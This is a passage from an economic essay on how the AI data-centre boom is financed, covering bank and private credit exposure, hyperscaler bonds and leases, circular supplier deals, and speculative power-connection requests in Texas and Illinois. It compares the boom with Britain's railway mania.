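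Banks still have a lot of exposure to AI, though. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the US central bank's November review of financial stability put the largest US banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion. That includes lending to big technology companies and electric utilities, many of which are safe borrowers. High-yield bond funds, life insurers, funds that lend to smaller companies, and other private lenders hold the riskier debt. Life insurers and pension funds hold the longest claims because they want decades of payments to match what they owe policyholders and pensioners. They would therefore still be owed money if the rent stopped in year eight.

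### Private lenders and neoclouds

Private credit funds raise money from institutions, lend it directly to companies and usually hold the loans until the borrowers repay. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the funds' outstanding loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion by January 2026, nearly 8% of all private credit. The average fund had about 5% of its lending in AI.

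These loans cost borrowers 6.2 percentage points more than a benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for other companies, and last 4.7 years on average. By the standard of the losing project, this pricing is not careless. A lender charging 6.2% a year for 4.7 years, all collected at the end, would ask for 126 on a loan of 95, close to the 130 that covers the risk. The owner would then lose 3 on average and would not build.

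Aldasoro and colleagues argue that these ordinary loan rates conflict with the extraordinary profits that AI share prices imply, so either lenders are underestimating the risks or shareholders are overestimating future cash flows. But lenders and shareholders could both be right. If the good outcome in the example were worth 300 instead of 130, the owner's shares would be far more valuable, but the lender would still need 130 back because its risk depends on the bad outcome. The loan data also cover firms in "big data" and cloud technology generally, so they are weak evidence about data centres in particular.

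The safety of a loan to a neocloud depends mostly on how long the neocloud's customers have signed for. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan at 10%, which it must repay in four equal yearly payments of about $25 million. Renting the chips to one customer brings in $30 million a year after running costs. If the customer signed for four years, the lender will be repaid as long as the customer stays solvent. If the customer leaves after two years and the chips then bring in only $20 million a year after running costs, the neocloud is $5 million a year short and still owes $44 million. If it defaults and the chips sell for $30 million, the lender loses $14 million.

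Chip designers sometimes make such loans safer. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve found that these companies may guarantee the resale value of chips that a borrower pledges to its lender. Nvidia has also backed the income of CoreWeave, a neocloud that spends much of what it borrows on Nvidia's chips. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that runs until April 2032.

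### Shareholders who sell early

Early shareholders are paid when they sell, which can be long before the company makes a profit. If a venture fund buys shares for $10 each and sells half of them to a later investor for $40 each, it has doubled its money even if the other half become worthless. The fund therefore has a reason to want later investors to be optimistic, whatever the company eventually earns.

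Private companies also sometimes let employees sell shares. OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. CoreWeave's three founders reportedly sold nearly $500 million of shares before the company went public in March 2025.

A fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt early buyers less than late ones. The company raised money in February 2026 at a value of $380 billion and was worth about $1.75 trillion at its first close in November. If the shares lost two-thirds of that price, the February investors would still be ahead, as long as the company hadn't issued many more shares in between, while someone who bought on the first day would have lost most of their money. Shortly before the listing, Fortune reported that the trading firm Jane Street stood to make $35 billion on Anthropic shares from the bankruptcy of the crypto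 exchange FTX. Early holders can make such gains without having misled anyone. Those who cannot sell yet could still lose their gains, and employees often have most of their wealth in one company.

### What the hyperscalers have borrowed

Until 2024, the hyperscalers could pay for almost everything out of their own cash. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Their bond sales rose from $20 billion in 2024 to $109 billion in 2025 and about $152 billion in the first four and a half months of 2026, according to IESE Insight (2026).

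S&P Global's reported figure for hyperscaler borrowing in 2026 is $326 billion. Other totals differ mainly because they cover different borrowers and kinds of debt. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Goldman Sachs (2026).

| What the total covers | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $228–296 billion |
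| Bonds of hyperscalers and related firms such as Nvidia, to late July | $225 billion |
| All AI-related bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings | About $368 billion |
| AI-related debt, Goldman Sachs's estimate | Nearly $500 billion |
| AI-related debt, another market estimate | $599 billion |
| Debt tied to advanced computing, the Fed's count to October | More than $680 billion |

The Fed's count is about five times the $130 billion for all of 2023, even though it leaves out some private placements and so misses part of what private credit funds lend. Advanced computing now accounts for about 31% of new bonds from creditworthy companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Insurers and pension funds that routinely buy such bonds are therefore acquiring a large exposure to AI without having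 decided to.

Bond buyers still treat the hyperscalers as very safe. In July, the typical bond from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta or Oracle with five to seven years to run paid 0.6 percentage points more than a risk-free one, according to Murugaboopathy (2026). If bondholders lose 60% in a default, that extra yield covers a default risk of about 1% a year. The gap was 0.5 points in 2025, so lenders had become only slightly more cautious.

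Of 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026, 78 were trading at higher yields in late July than at issue, typically by 0.22 percentage points. An increase of that size means a loss of 2% to 3% for investors who bought a new twenty-year bond. Some of the loss is unrelated to AI, because government bond yields also rose during the year.

Brill (2026), who manages bonds for the investment firm Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that credit may determine the pace of AI. If bond buyers asked for much higher interest rates, a company with negative free cash flow would have to build less or sell more shares.

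### Leases, guarantees and Meta's campus in Louisiana

Hyperscalers also use data centres that other companies borrow to build. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate company owns the data centre and the hyperscaler is a minority shareholder in that company. The company borrows from private lenders and repays them out of the rent the hyperscaler has promised to pay. The debt mostly stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, although the hyperscaler provides most of the money to repay it. BIS calls this shadow borrowing.

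Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a large example. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build it, at a cost of about $27 billion for the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment. Blue Owl's funds took 80%, and Meta kept 20%. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta immediately received about $3 billion back. The funds raised part of their share by selling bonds privately to the asset manager PIMCO and others. Meta oversees construction and will rent the whole campus once it is ready.

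Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. That is far too short to repay $27 billion, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit.

*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Meta's guarantees at up to $28 billion. If most of that is for the Louisiana campus, it covers roughly the full cost of the campus, and the bondholders depend more on Meta's ability to pay than on demand for AI. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers payments "not probable".

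Meta decided to build and keeps most of the risk, unlike the owner who puts in 5 and walks away. But investors who look at its reported debt may think Meta is safer than it is, and pay too much for its shares or bonds.

The Fed found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started at seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle), plus more than $2 trillion of purchase contracts and guarantees. Their ordinary debt is around $800 billion. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the larger figure from the companies' filings around the end of June:

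| Type of obligation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Signed leases that have not begun | $1.14 trillion |
| Orders from suppliers, for example for chips and energy | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their upper limits | $0.115 trillion |

Most of the $3 trillion is the companies' own future bills, including $329 billion of leases at Microsoft. The total also includes payments due over many years, without discounting them. If the leases called for equal payments over 15 years, $1.14 trillion would be worth about $790 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. The $3 trillion is therefore much too high as a measure of hidden debt. But it leaves out tenants, developers and AI developers whose failure would hurt the seven companies, so it may understate their exposure. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports that Mark Habib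 of S&P Global Ratings thinks hyperscalers may carry more AI debt than the public can see.

### Promises to buy computing

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, when its annualised revenue was around $20 billion. The commitments included $250 billion for Microsoft's Azure and $38 billion for AWS. In February 2026 OpenAI reportedly told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030. That figure covers a shorter period, but it also suggests that some of the $1.4 trillion was flexible.

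A developer can't easily borrow against a 20-year lease from a tenant that loses money, so a richer company often backs the tenant. For example, OpenAI will rent computing space at a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio. In August Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay rent there, Cape Fear Advisors reports. The guarantee begins as each lease starts and shrinks over 20 years. Its upper limit is nearly as large as all the guarantees that the seven companies had outstanding in June.

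In the earlier example, a supplier with a queue of paying customers gained nothing from a guarantee. Nvidia has such a queue, but it may be preparing for a time when chips are easier to get, or trying to stop OpenAI from switching to other chips. A less worrying possibility is that customers lack buildings and power, and Nvidia can't sell them chips they have nowhere to plug in. Whatever the reason, Nvidia would probably have to pay out on the guarantee while its own chip sales were falling, because demand for AI would probably be weak if OpenAI couldn't pay its rent.

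Google has backed Anthropic's leases on data centres in Kentucky. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* that such a deal can also secure rights to the capacity. Google runs a cloud business, so it could use a data centre that Anthropic gave up, whereas Nvidia would probably have to find another tenant.

### A circular deal, step by step

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, who uses the money to buy from the supplier. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced such a deal in November 2025.

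1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, which would run on Nvidia's chips. If the investors paid the full $15 billion, Anthropic would need to find at least another $15 billion from its customers or from other investors.
3. Microsoft spends part of the $30 billion on chips. The companies didn't publish the amount, but suppose it is half.
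4. Microsoft reports $30 billion of revenue over the life of the contract, and Nvidia reports $15 billion. Neither counts its investment as a cost, because it received shares in return.

The two suppliers would have $45 billion of revenue between them, but as little as $15 billion of it would come from outside the two companies. If the chips cost Nvidia $5 billion to supply, it would pay out $15 billion in all and take in $15 billion, so it would get its Anthropic shares for nothing. But if Anthropic would have bought the same computing anyway, Nvidia has made an ordinary investment.

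So far, the deal looks sound. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded the whole $30 billion commitment, though it has many other bills, and the shares have risen several times over. If Anthropic's sales had stalled, Nvidia would have kept its payment for the chips but lost its investment. Microsoft would have lost its investment and a large customer, and been left with the chips.

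That suggests testing other deals by asking how much of its bill the customer could pay without the supplier's money. Outsiders often can't work this out. Quartz (2026) reports a BIS warning that companies disclose the terms of circular deals poorly, and that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once. If two lenders each lend $70 million against the same $100 million of chips, each thinks it is well covered, but together they are short by $40 million. In the BIS's own model of the investment race, stress could spread along chains of these links.

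### Why the borrowing may be sound

The main defence of this borrowing is that most of the debt belongs to companies with very large profits. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August that he did not see a bubble and was "not as worried" about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were managing it (The Star, *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, 2026). This is a good argument about Alphabet's bonds, but it is weaker for neoclouds and for vehicles whose tenants are AI developers, except where a strong company has guaranteed their obligations.

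Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, itself a large private lender, found that data-centre building was less than half as large as the housing boom at its height, when housing made up 6.6% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of 3.63% of GDP a year would be slightly more than half that peak. Size isn't the only thing that matters, and Aldasoro and colleagues found that the dot-com boom was small relative to the economy but was followed by the largest slowdown among the past investment booms they studied.

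Long contracts protect lenders against a temporary fall in demand. A neocloud whose customer has signed for four years can repay a four-year loan even if rents halve in the second year. Lenders lose this protection if the customer fails, and much of this debt depends on payments from a handful of customers. When the contract is shorter than the loan, as at Hyperion, the lender also needs the guarantee.

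Supplier finance is also normal. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and are often well placed to do so because they know what a used car is worth and can resell one that the buyer gives up. Nvidia also knows more than a bank about what an old chip can still do. But a carmaker's customers mostly repay out of wages that don't depend on car sales, while many of Nvidia's customers can repay only if AI sells. Telecoms suppliers that lent to their customers in the 1990s had the same problem.

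The argument that strong cash flow protects the hyperscalers is weaker than it was a year ago. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027. If that forecast is right, these companies will add debt in the same years that many of the new leases begin.

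## Why developers ask for more sites and power than they will use

Lenders and chip suppliers mostly get involved after someone has decided to build a data centre. Site developers start earlier and propose far more data centres than anyone is likely to build. A proposal costs very little, so a developer who files ten may understand the market well, even though so many proposals can look like overbuilding.

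### What a site developer sells

A developer often starts by buying an option on land, which is the right to buy it at a fixed price within a set period. The developer then asks the local utility or grid operator for a power connection, and the request joins the interconnection queue. While engineers study the request, the developer applies for permits and looks for a tenant. If everything works, the developer has a site with power and can sell it, lease it, or take out a construction loan and build on it.

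Suppose a developer has an option to buy a field for $10 million and asks for a connection of 300 megawatts. The option, the application and the paperwork cost $0.2 million. With a connection the field would sell for $40 million, a gain of $30 million, but there is only a 10% chance of getting one. On average the request is worth 0.1 × 30 − 0.2, or $2.8 million. The developer should file it, even though nine in ten such requests will fail.

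None of this requires a wrong belief about AI, only a buyer for the site.

Now suppose the utility requires a deposit of $50,000 a megawatt, which the developer forfeits if the project fails. The deposit comes to $15 million, and with a 90% chance of failure, the expected loss on it is $13.5 million. The developer would now lose $10.7 million on average by making the request, so it drops it. Other developers do the same if their chance of success is below about one in three. A developer with a signed tenant and a 60% chance of success still expects to come out $11.8 million ahead and stays in the queue.

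A company that intends to build has reason to request power at more than one site. Suppose it needs one 300-megawatt site, and each site has an independent 30% chance of getting power in time. One request gives it a 30% chance of getting a powered site, and five give it 83%. The fifth request adds only about 7 percentage points, but if a powered site is worth $30 million to the company and a request costs $0.2 million, that request adds $2.2 million in expected value. The company would then have 1,500 megawatts of requests in the queues but use only 300.

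Developers also benefit from filing early. As The Next Web's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* explains, a company's place in the queue can determine when it gets connected, so a company that waits until its project is ready may end up behind a speculative request filed two years earlier. Longer queues presumably make an early place more valuable, which gives even careful developers a reason to file sooner.

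### The queue in Texas

The Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had about 48 gigawatts of requests from data centres and other large users in 2023. By August 2026 it had more than 474 gigawatts, according to a Reuters review carried in Allwork.Space's *AI Infrastructure Boom Hits A New Bottleneck* (2026). That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand, and data centres account for about 90% of the requested power. ERCOT built its old review process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025, as ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports.

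Reuters also found about 270 gigawatts of data-centre requests at ten large utilities elsewhere in the Midwest, the Mid-Atlantic and the South. Adding the requests in Texas brings the total to more than 700 gigawatts, which is over ten times what US data centres are estimated to use now and nearly four times the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects builders to finish by 2032.

The 700-gigawatt figure is a poor measure of what developers plan to build. Some utilities report only projects with signed contracts, while others include inquiries. A company considering one data centre in either Ohio or Texas may appear in both states' totals.

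An April 2026 breakdown in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* shows that most Texas projects were at an early stage.

| Stage in April 2026 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22.0 |
| Approved to switch on, but not yet running | 3.2 |
| Running | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

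The 5.9 gigawatts already running is 1.3% of the total, but that isn't a success rate, because most of the requests were recent and some were for dates as late as 2033. The 321 gigawatts without studies is more informative, because it means almost three-quarters of the queue had not reached a step that takes some engineering work.

### The freeze and the audit

In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a stricter process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies all qualifying projects of 75 megawatts or more together instead of one at a time. To enter, developers had to meet conditions such as providing financial security. Bracewell (2026) reports that developers applied with projects totaling about 205 gigawatts, which is less than half of the queue. Some of the other projects may be waiting for the next batch, which ERCOT plans to start around June 2027.

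The utility Oncor saw a sharper drop. It had 298 gigawatts of requests and put 127 gigawatts in the forecast it sent to ERCOT before the Batch Zero conditions came out, but only about 44 gigawatts qualified, according to Utility Dive. Meanwhile, its requests had grown by 9 gigawatts in a quarter, as one would expect if the stricter conditions applied only at a later stage.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to verify every data-centre project in the process before letting any more connect. ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more and postponed Batch Zero. Under the audit described in ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), developers who say they are close to building have to show, for example, that they have ordered construction of the grid connection, signed binding contracts with builders and found a customer.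 Many had only made a legal declaration that they had done these things. ERCOT can now ask for purchase orders and contracts, and inspect sites that expect power before April 2027. It will disqualify projects that fail the audit or don't reply.

Some of the conditions are still fairly easy to meet. An option agreement is enough to prove control of a site, so the developer with the $10 million field would meet that condition. Abbott's order also covers ownership, tax incentives and water use, but regulators told a legislative committee that they had no explicit authority over these questions and would rely on voluntary answers (Holland & Knight, 2026).

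As of early December the audit's results are not out. ERCOT aims to file its report by 10 December, a week before regulators meet to discuss it, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). In a partial result from August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the technical models that show how a data centre would behave on the grid and found only about 18% acceptable at first review. Developers have 24 days to correct a model, and they had submitted the data in very different ways, so the low pass rate is better evidence of hasty applications than of fake ones.

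The freeze also stopped 17 large users, mostly data centres, that had finished every step except ERCOT's final approval. Together they would eventually draw 6.6 gigawatts. The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is up to about $300,000 a megawatt.

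A freeze is therefore a crude way to remove speculative requests. A developer who has spent $0.2 million on a field loses almost nothing by waiting four months, while one with a finished hall and a tenant loses four months of rent. Forfeited deposits instead cost most to the developers whose projects are least likely to happen.

### What happened when Exelon required collateral

In January 2026 ComEd, Exelon's utility in northern Illinois, announced its first transmission security agreements. A developer who wants 50 megawatts or more has to put up collateral and promise to pay transmission charges for ten years, whether or not the data centre uses the lines. The first eight agreements covered more than 6.5 gigawatts and $2 billion of charges, according to T&D World (2026), or about $31,000 per megawatt per year.

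At that rate, a developer who asks for 300 megawatts owes about $9 million a year. If the data centre opens but draws only 100 megawatts, it uses about $3 million worth of service, but the developer still owes the full $9 million. Without the agreement, ComEd's other customers would have to cover the $6 million difference.

On 30 July Exelon published new totals, which T&D World (2026) compares with those of early May.

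| Gigawatts of data-centre demand | Early May 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability, with a signed agreement | 8 | 4 | –50% |
| High probability, no agreement yet | 10 | 7 | –30% |
| All high-probability projects | 18 | 11 | –39% |
| Possible later projects | 43 | 25 | –42% |

Exelon's finance chief, Jeanne Jones, said the company had "weeded out speculative projects". Exelon (2024) was already limiting its forecast to projects with signed engineering agreements or deposits, and the 18 gigawatts covered the projects it thought likely to go ahead.

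We would expect a sharp fall if short-term incentives were behind many of the requests, but Exelon's totals count plans rather than construction, and about 60% of the high-probability demand remained. That demand was still about 11 gigawatts in late October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Exelon Q3 2026* (2026), so the first cut was not the start of a collapse.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the missing 7 gigawatts were never real, for several reasons.

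- One project may account for a lot of the drop. ComEd cancelled its agreement with the developer of a planned 1.8-gigawatt campus in Joliet, Illinois, according to Howland (2026), in *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%*. If Exelon had counted it in May, it would explain a quarter of the fall by itself.
- The collateral is large enough to put off serious developers. They posted about $1 billion for 4 gigawatts, or $250,000 a megawatt. For a developer who hopes to make $30 million by selling a 300-megawatt site, and who would lose all the collateral on failure, the request is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 72%. Someone with a good site and a 60% chance would withdraw.
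- Some companies may have moved their projects to a utility with easier terms. If so, the rule changed where they plan to build, and the total for the country fell by less.
- Local opposition or dearer borrowing could have stopped some projects in the same three months. Oncor's rising total is weak evidence against a nationwide fall in interest, but Oncor was counting requests that cost much less to make.

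Outsiders can't easily check these explanations because Exelon doesn't name the customers or the sites, as BTW Media notes. The remaining total of 11 gigawatts may also still be too high, because only 4 have collateral behind them. The other 7 have reached an advanced stage of design but didn't need collateral to get there.

### Fees and deposits elsewhere

The utility AEP Ohio's data-centre pipeline fell by more than half after the state adopted new rules in 2025. The rules include study fees of up to $100,000, according to Reuters. A fee that size would barely matter to the developer in the invented case, since it reduces the value of the request from $2.8 million to $2.7 million. The more important rule is probably the one requiring new data centres to pay, over many years, for at least 85% of the power they ask for, even if they use less.

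Less evidence is available for Pennsylvania than for Ohio or Illinois, but the pattern is similar. Developers have proposed more than 100 data centres there but have sought the necessary permits for only 20. An official in the governor's office told Reuters that most of the proposals had neither a power source nor a customer. On 18 August Governor Josh Shapiro ordered stricter permitting and more disclosure about intended users for projects of 25 megawatts or more.

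Such rules are spreading, but Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that shifting state policies and the way utilities make their profits are hindering them.

### Why a utility may like a large forecast

A regulated utility earns a return on the money it invests, and customers pay that return through their bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on new lines, including $500 million of shareholders' money, on which regulators allow a 9.5% return. Shareholders earn $47.5 million a year, even if half the data centres the lines were meant for never open. A high demand forecast helps the utility argue that it needs the lines.

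Exelon told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for a return on equity of 9% to 10%. Its shares fell 3% on the day it cut its data-centre total, which suggests that investors value a long pipeline. But Exelon made the cut itself, and it kept its $41.7 billion investment plan and its target for earnings growth. Oncor says its $47.5 billion plan includes nothing for projects in Batch Zero. Both companies' current plans therefore seem to depend less on speculative requests than the headline totals might suggest. Utilities also have to worry that regulators will refuse to let them charge customers for unused lines.

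Other customers can pay for inflated requests before anyone builds a power line. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and it forecasts demand to decide how much capacity to buy. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of extra cost over roughly the last four auctions to existing and forecast data centres. In the December 2025 auction, they accounted for $6.5 billion, or 40% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). Some of this cost comes from data centres that are already running, so speculation doesn't explain all of it.

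*Exelon's 40% Forecast Drop Offers a Warning for Ohio* (2026), from the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, argues that every utility should test demand as Exelon did before spending billions to meet it. The association's members buy a lot of electricity, so they gain from lower forecasts. *The data center debacle*, from the energy research group IEEFA, warns that households could end up paying for gas and power lines built for an AI boom that slows down.

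If grid operators discount the queue too heavily, though, they will build too few lines and power plants, and some data centres with real customers will have to wait. Their chips could then sit idle for lack of power, as some of Microsoft's did. PJM's spokesman, Jeff Shields, told Reuters that "the load is showing up" faster than new power plants.

### Races, herds and land

Developers overbuilt offices and houses long before any of them requested a 300-megawatt power connection. The research on why they overbuild consists of theory and history from other kinds of property, so it can only suggest what to look for in data centres.

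Steven Grenadier's *The Strategic Exercise of Options* (1996) models two property owners who each choose when to put up a new building. Each new building takes rent from the other owner. The model can produce a rush to build while demand is falling. When demand is strong, neither owner gains by going first, because the other would follow at once. If each would earn $5 million by building now but could expect $12 million by waiting for a better moment, both wait.

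Suppose two owners could each build, but demand has weakened until there is room for only one new building. If one builds now and the other waits, the builder earns $10 million and the other loses $6 million. If both build, each loses $2 million, and if both wait, each expects to earn $4 million. Building is better whatever the other owner does, so both build and both lose money. Developers may therefore keep building after rents start to fall without knowing of any demand that others have missed.

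*Developers, Herding, and Overbuilding* (2012), by Gregory DeCoster and William Strange, applies theories of copying to property. Some developers copy others to protect their reputations, like Dev, the chief executive who built because Carla had. Others copy because they treat other people's buildings as evidence that they should build too. Suppose each developer's research is right two times in three, and two developers have built because their research was favourable. A third, whose research is unfavourable, has two findings for building and one against, so the odds still favour building by two to one, and the third builds too. A fourth then sees three buildings, although only two of the developers had favourable research. A public queue for power could have a similar effect, because developers can see where others want power without knowing how few of them have a tenant.

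Charles Nathanson and Eric Zwick's *Arrested Development* (2018) studies land speculation during the US housing boom of the 2000s. Optimists find it easier to bet on land than on houses, because someone who buys many houses has to find tenants and look after them. Nathanson and Zwick argue that plentiful empty land can attract speculators and make the boom larger, even though it also lets builders add houses, which might be expected to keep prices down. This helps to explain why prices rose so much in some places where building was easy. Large US homebuilders nearly tripled their land holdings between 2001 and 2005, while their construction grew much more slowly, and they later took heavy losses on the land.

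Fields with a place in the queue for power resemble houses in some ways. A few optimists can control many sites through cheap options, and a pessimist has no practical way to bet against a particular field. Land prices could therefore become too high even if shares in cloud companies are fairly priced. Companies routinely rent finished data centres, so owning one is less awkward than owning a hundred houses, which weakens the comparison. But finished data centres cost far more than options on land, so speculators would probably still prefer the land.

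### Halls without a tenant

On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 300-megawatt building would cost about $3.3 billion before any chips. If it stood empty for a year, the cost of capital alone would be $330 million at 10%. The paper request for the same site cost $0.2 million, so a thousand abandoned requests would cost developers $200 million, less than one such building left empty for a year.

The property firm CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends* for the first half of 2025 put the vacancy rate in the main markets at 1.6%, a record low, and found that tenants had already leased about three-quarters of the space under construction. Developers who expected a shortage were right at that point, and most had customers for what they were building.

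The concern is the remaining quarter of the space under construction, which has no tenants yet and doesn't count toward the vacancy rate until the halls open. Suppose a market has 100 halls, 2 of them empty, and developers are building 40 more, 30 of which have tenants. If the other 10 never find tenants, vacancy rises from 2% to nearly 9% even though no existing customer has left. A lease signed in advance helps only if the tenant can still pay when the hall opens.

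CBRE's figures are also more than a year old. Large data centres commonly take around two years to build, so many of the halls that opened in early 2025 were started in about 2023, when the whole Texas queue was 48 gigawatts. Projects from the much longer queue of 2026 will mostly open in 2028 or later, if their developers build them at all.

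## What railways, telecoms fibre and dot-com shares show

In the autumn of 1845, Britain had a queue much like the one in Texas, with an estimated 1,263 proposed railways heading for Parliament. A company needed Parliament to approve its line before it could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved thousands of miles of railway. Share prices fell by two-thirds, but companies kept building for years.

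People who call AI a bubble usually point to that episode or to the late 1990s. The late 1990s are easier to understand as two booms. Investors paid extraordinary prices for internet companies that owned little equipment, while telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. The questions for each boom are whether shares were overvalued, whether companies built too much, who was paid early and what remained afterwards.

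### Britain's railway mania

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) traces Britain's railway boom through the mileage Parliament approved, which rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Only about 2,400 miles were open at the start of the rush. By 1850 Parliament was approving 8 miles a year. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces. That was 6.7% of the country's output, according to the historian Brian Mitchell's figures, cited in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015).

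Share prices had peaked two years earlier, in August 1845. Building continued because companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it. If a line costs £1 million and will be worth £500,000 when it opens, a company that has already spent £600,000 should spend the remaining £400,000, even though it should never have started. Owners of half-finished data centres would face the same choice, so a crash in AI shares might not stop construction quickly, and a glut could keep growing afterwards.

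### Were railway shares overvalued?

In *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, Campbell (2010) compared railways already running in 1843 with twenty large companies in other industries, such as banks, canals and docks.

| | January 1843 | Peak | End of 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway share prices (index) | 1,000 | 1,718 (August 1845) | 727 |
| Yearly railway dividend per £100 of paid-up capital | £4.30 | £7.20 (July 1847) | £2.90 |
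| Other companies' share prices (index) | 1,000 | 1,152 (when railway shares peaked) | 1,042 |

Railway share prices rose about as much as dividends (72% against 67%) and fell about as much from their peaks (58% against 60%). Prices turned about two years before dividends did, as they would if investors could anticipate dividends some way ahead.

Campbell tested this for each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, using an equation that in simplified form is

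P/Z = a + b × D/Z + c × G + d × R + terms for size and risk

Here P is a company's share price, Z the capital its shareholders had paid in per share, D its yearly dividend and G the growth in its dividend over the following two years. R is 1 for a railway and 0 for any other company, so d measures how much more investors paid for a railway than for a similar company in another industry. Without the growth term, railways looked significantly overpriced in 31 to 110 of the weeks, depending on the method, but they didn't look overpriced in any week once it was included.

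This is good evidence that investors were not ignoring dividends, but the test assumes they could see only two years ahead. If investors required a return of 4.5% and expected a dividend of £7.20 to last for ever, they would pay £160 for the share. If the dividend instead dropped permanently to £2.90 after five years, the share would be worth only about £83. The £160 price would look fair on a two-year test, despite being nearly twice what the share turned out to be worth. When Campbell included five years of actual dividend growth, 9 to 17 weeks of overpricing reappeared. He suggests that investors forecast the next couple of years well but did not expect the later decline.

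Odlyzko thinks investors should have expected railway revenue to fall short, because the plans required an implausible amount of traffic. He compares them to a 50,000-seat stadium that needs at least 150,000 spectators to break even. Railways took in £6 million in 1845, and investors were implicitly counting on about £60 million by the early 1850s, more than a tenth of the whole economy. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

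Investors also had demand forecasts from "traffic takers", whom railway companies employed to count the people and goods already moving by road and canal and estimate how many would switch to rail. These forecasts were remarkably accurate in the 1830s but failed badly in the 1840s, partly because the method did not account for competition between railways.

Investors in British railways were right that the network would grow large, but they expected it too soon. They had hoped for 20,000 to 30,000 miles of track by about 1851. The network's revenue was £109 million in 1905, and it reached about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. At a required return of 4.5%, a pound that arrives 25 years late is worth only a third as much, so investors can be ruined even if the growth they expected eventually comes.

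The two accounts partly concern different companies. Campbell's sample covers established railways that could pay dividends and leaves out the hundreds of new companies that existed mainly on paper. Odlyzko's argument concerns the revenue of the whole planned network. His evidence of overbuilding seems stronger than his evidence that shares in lines already running were absurdly priced. Pástor and Veronesi's theory is that prices fall when a technology spreads so widely that investors can no longer diversify its risk away. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested this on daily railway prices and found little evidence for it.

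### Why profitable railways overbuilt

Between 1843 and 1850, the length of the railway network grew by 205% and the number of passengers by 180%, but passenger revenue grew by only 109%. Passenger revenue per mile of line therefore fell by almost a third. A data centre could likewise be busy and still earn its owners less than they expected.

Campbell and Turner found two main reasons for the drop. New lines ran through less populated districts, and many of them duplicated existing routes. In 1843 passengers had no alternative rail route for 67% of the sections of line between stations, but by 1850 that had fallen to 29%.

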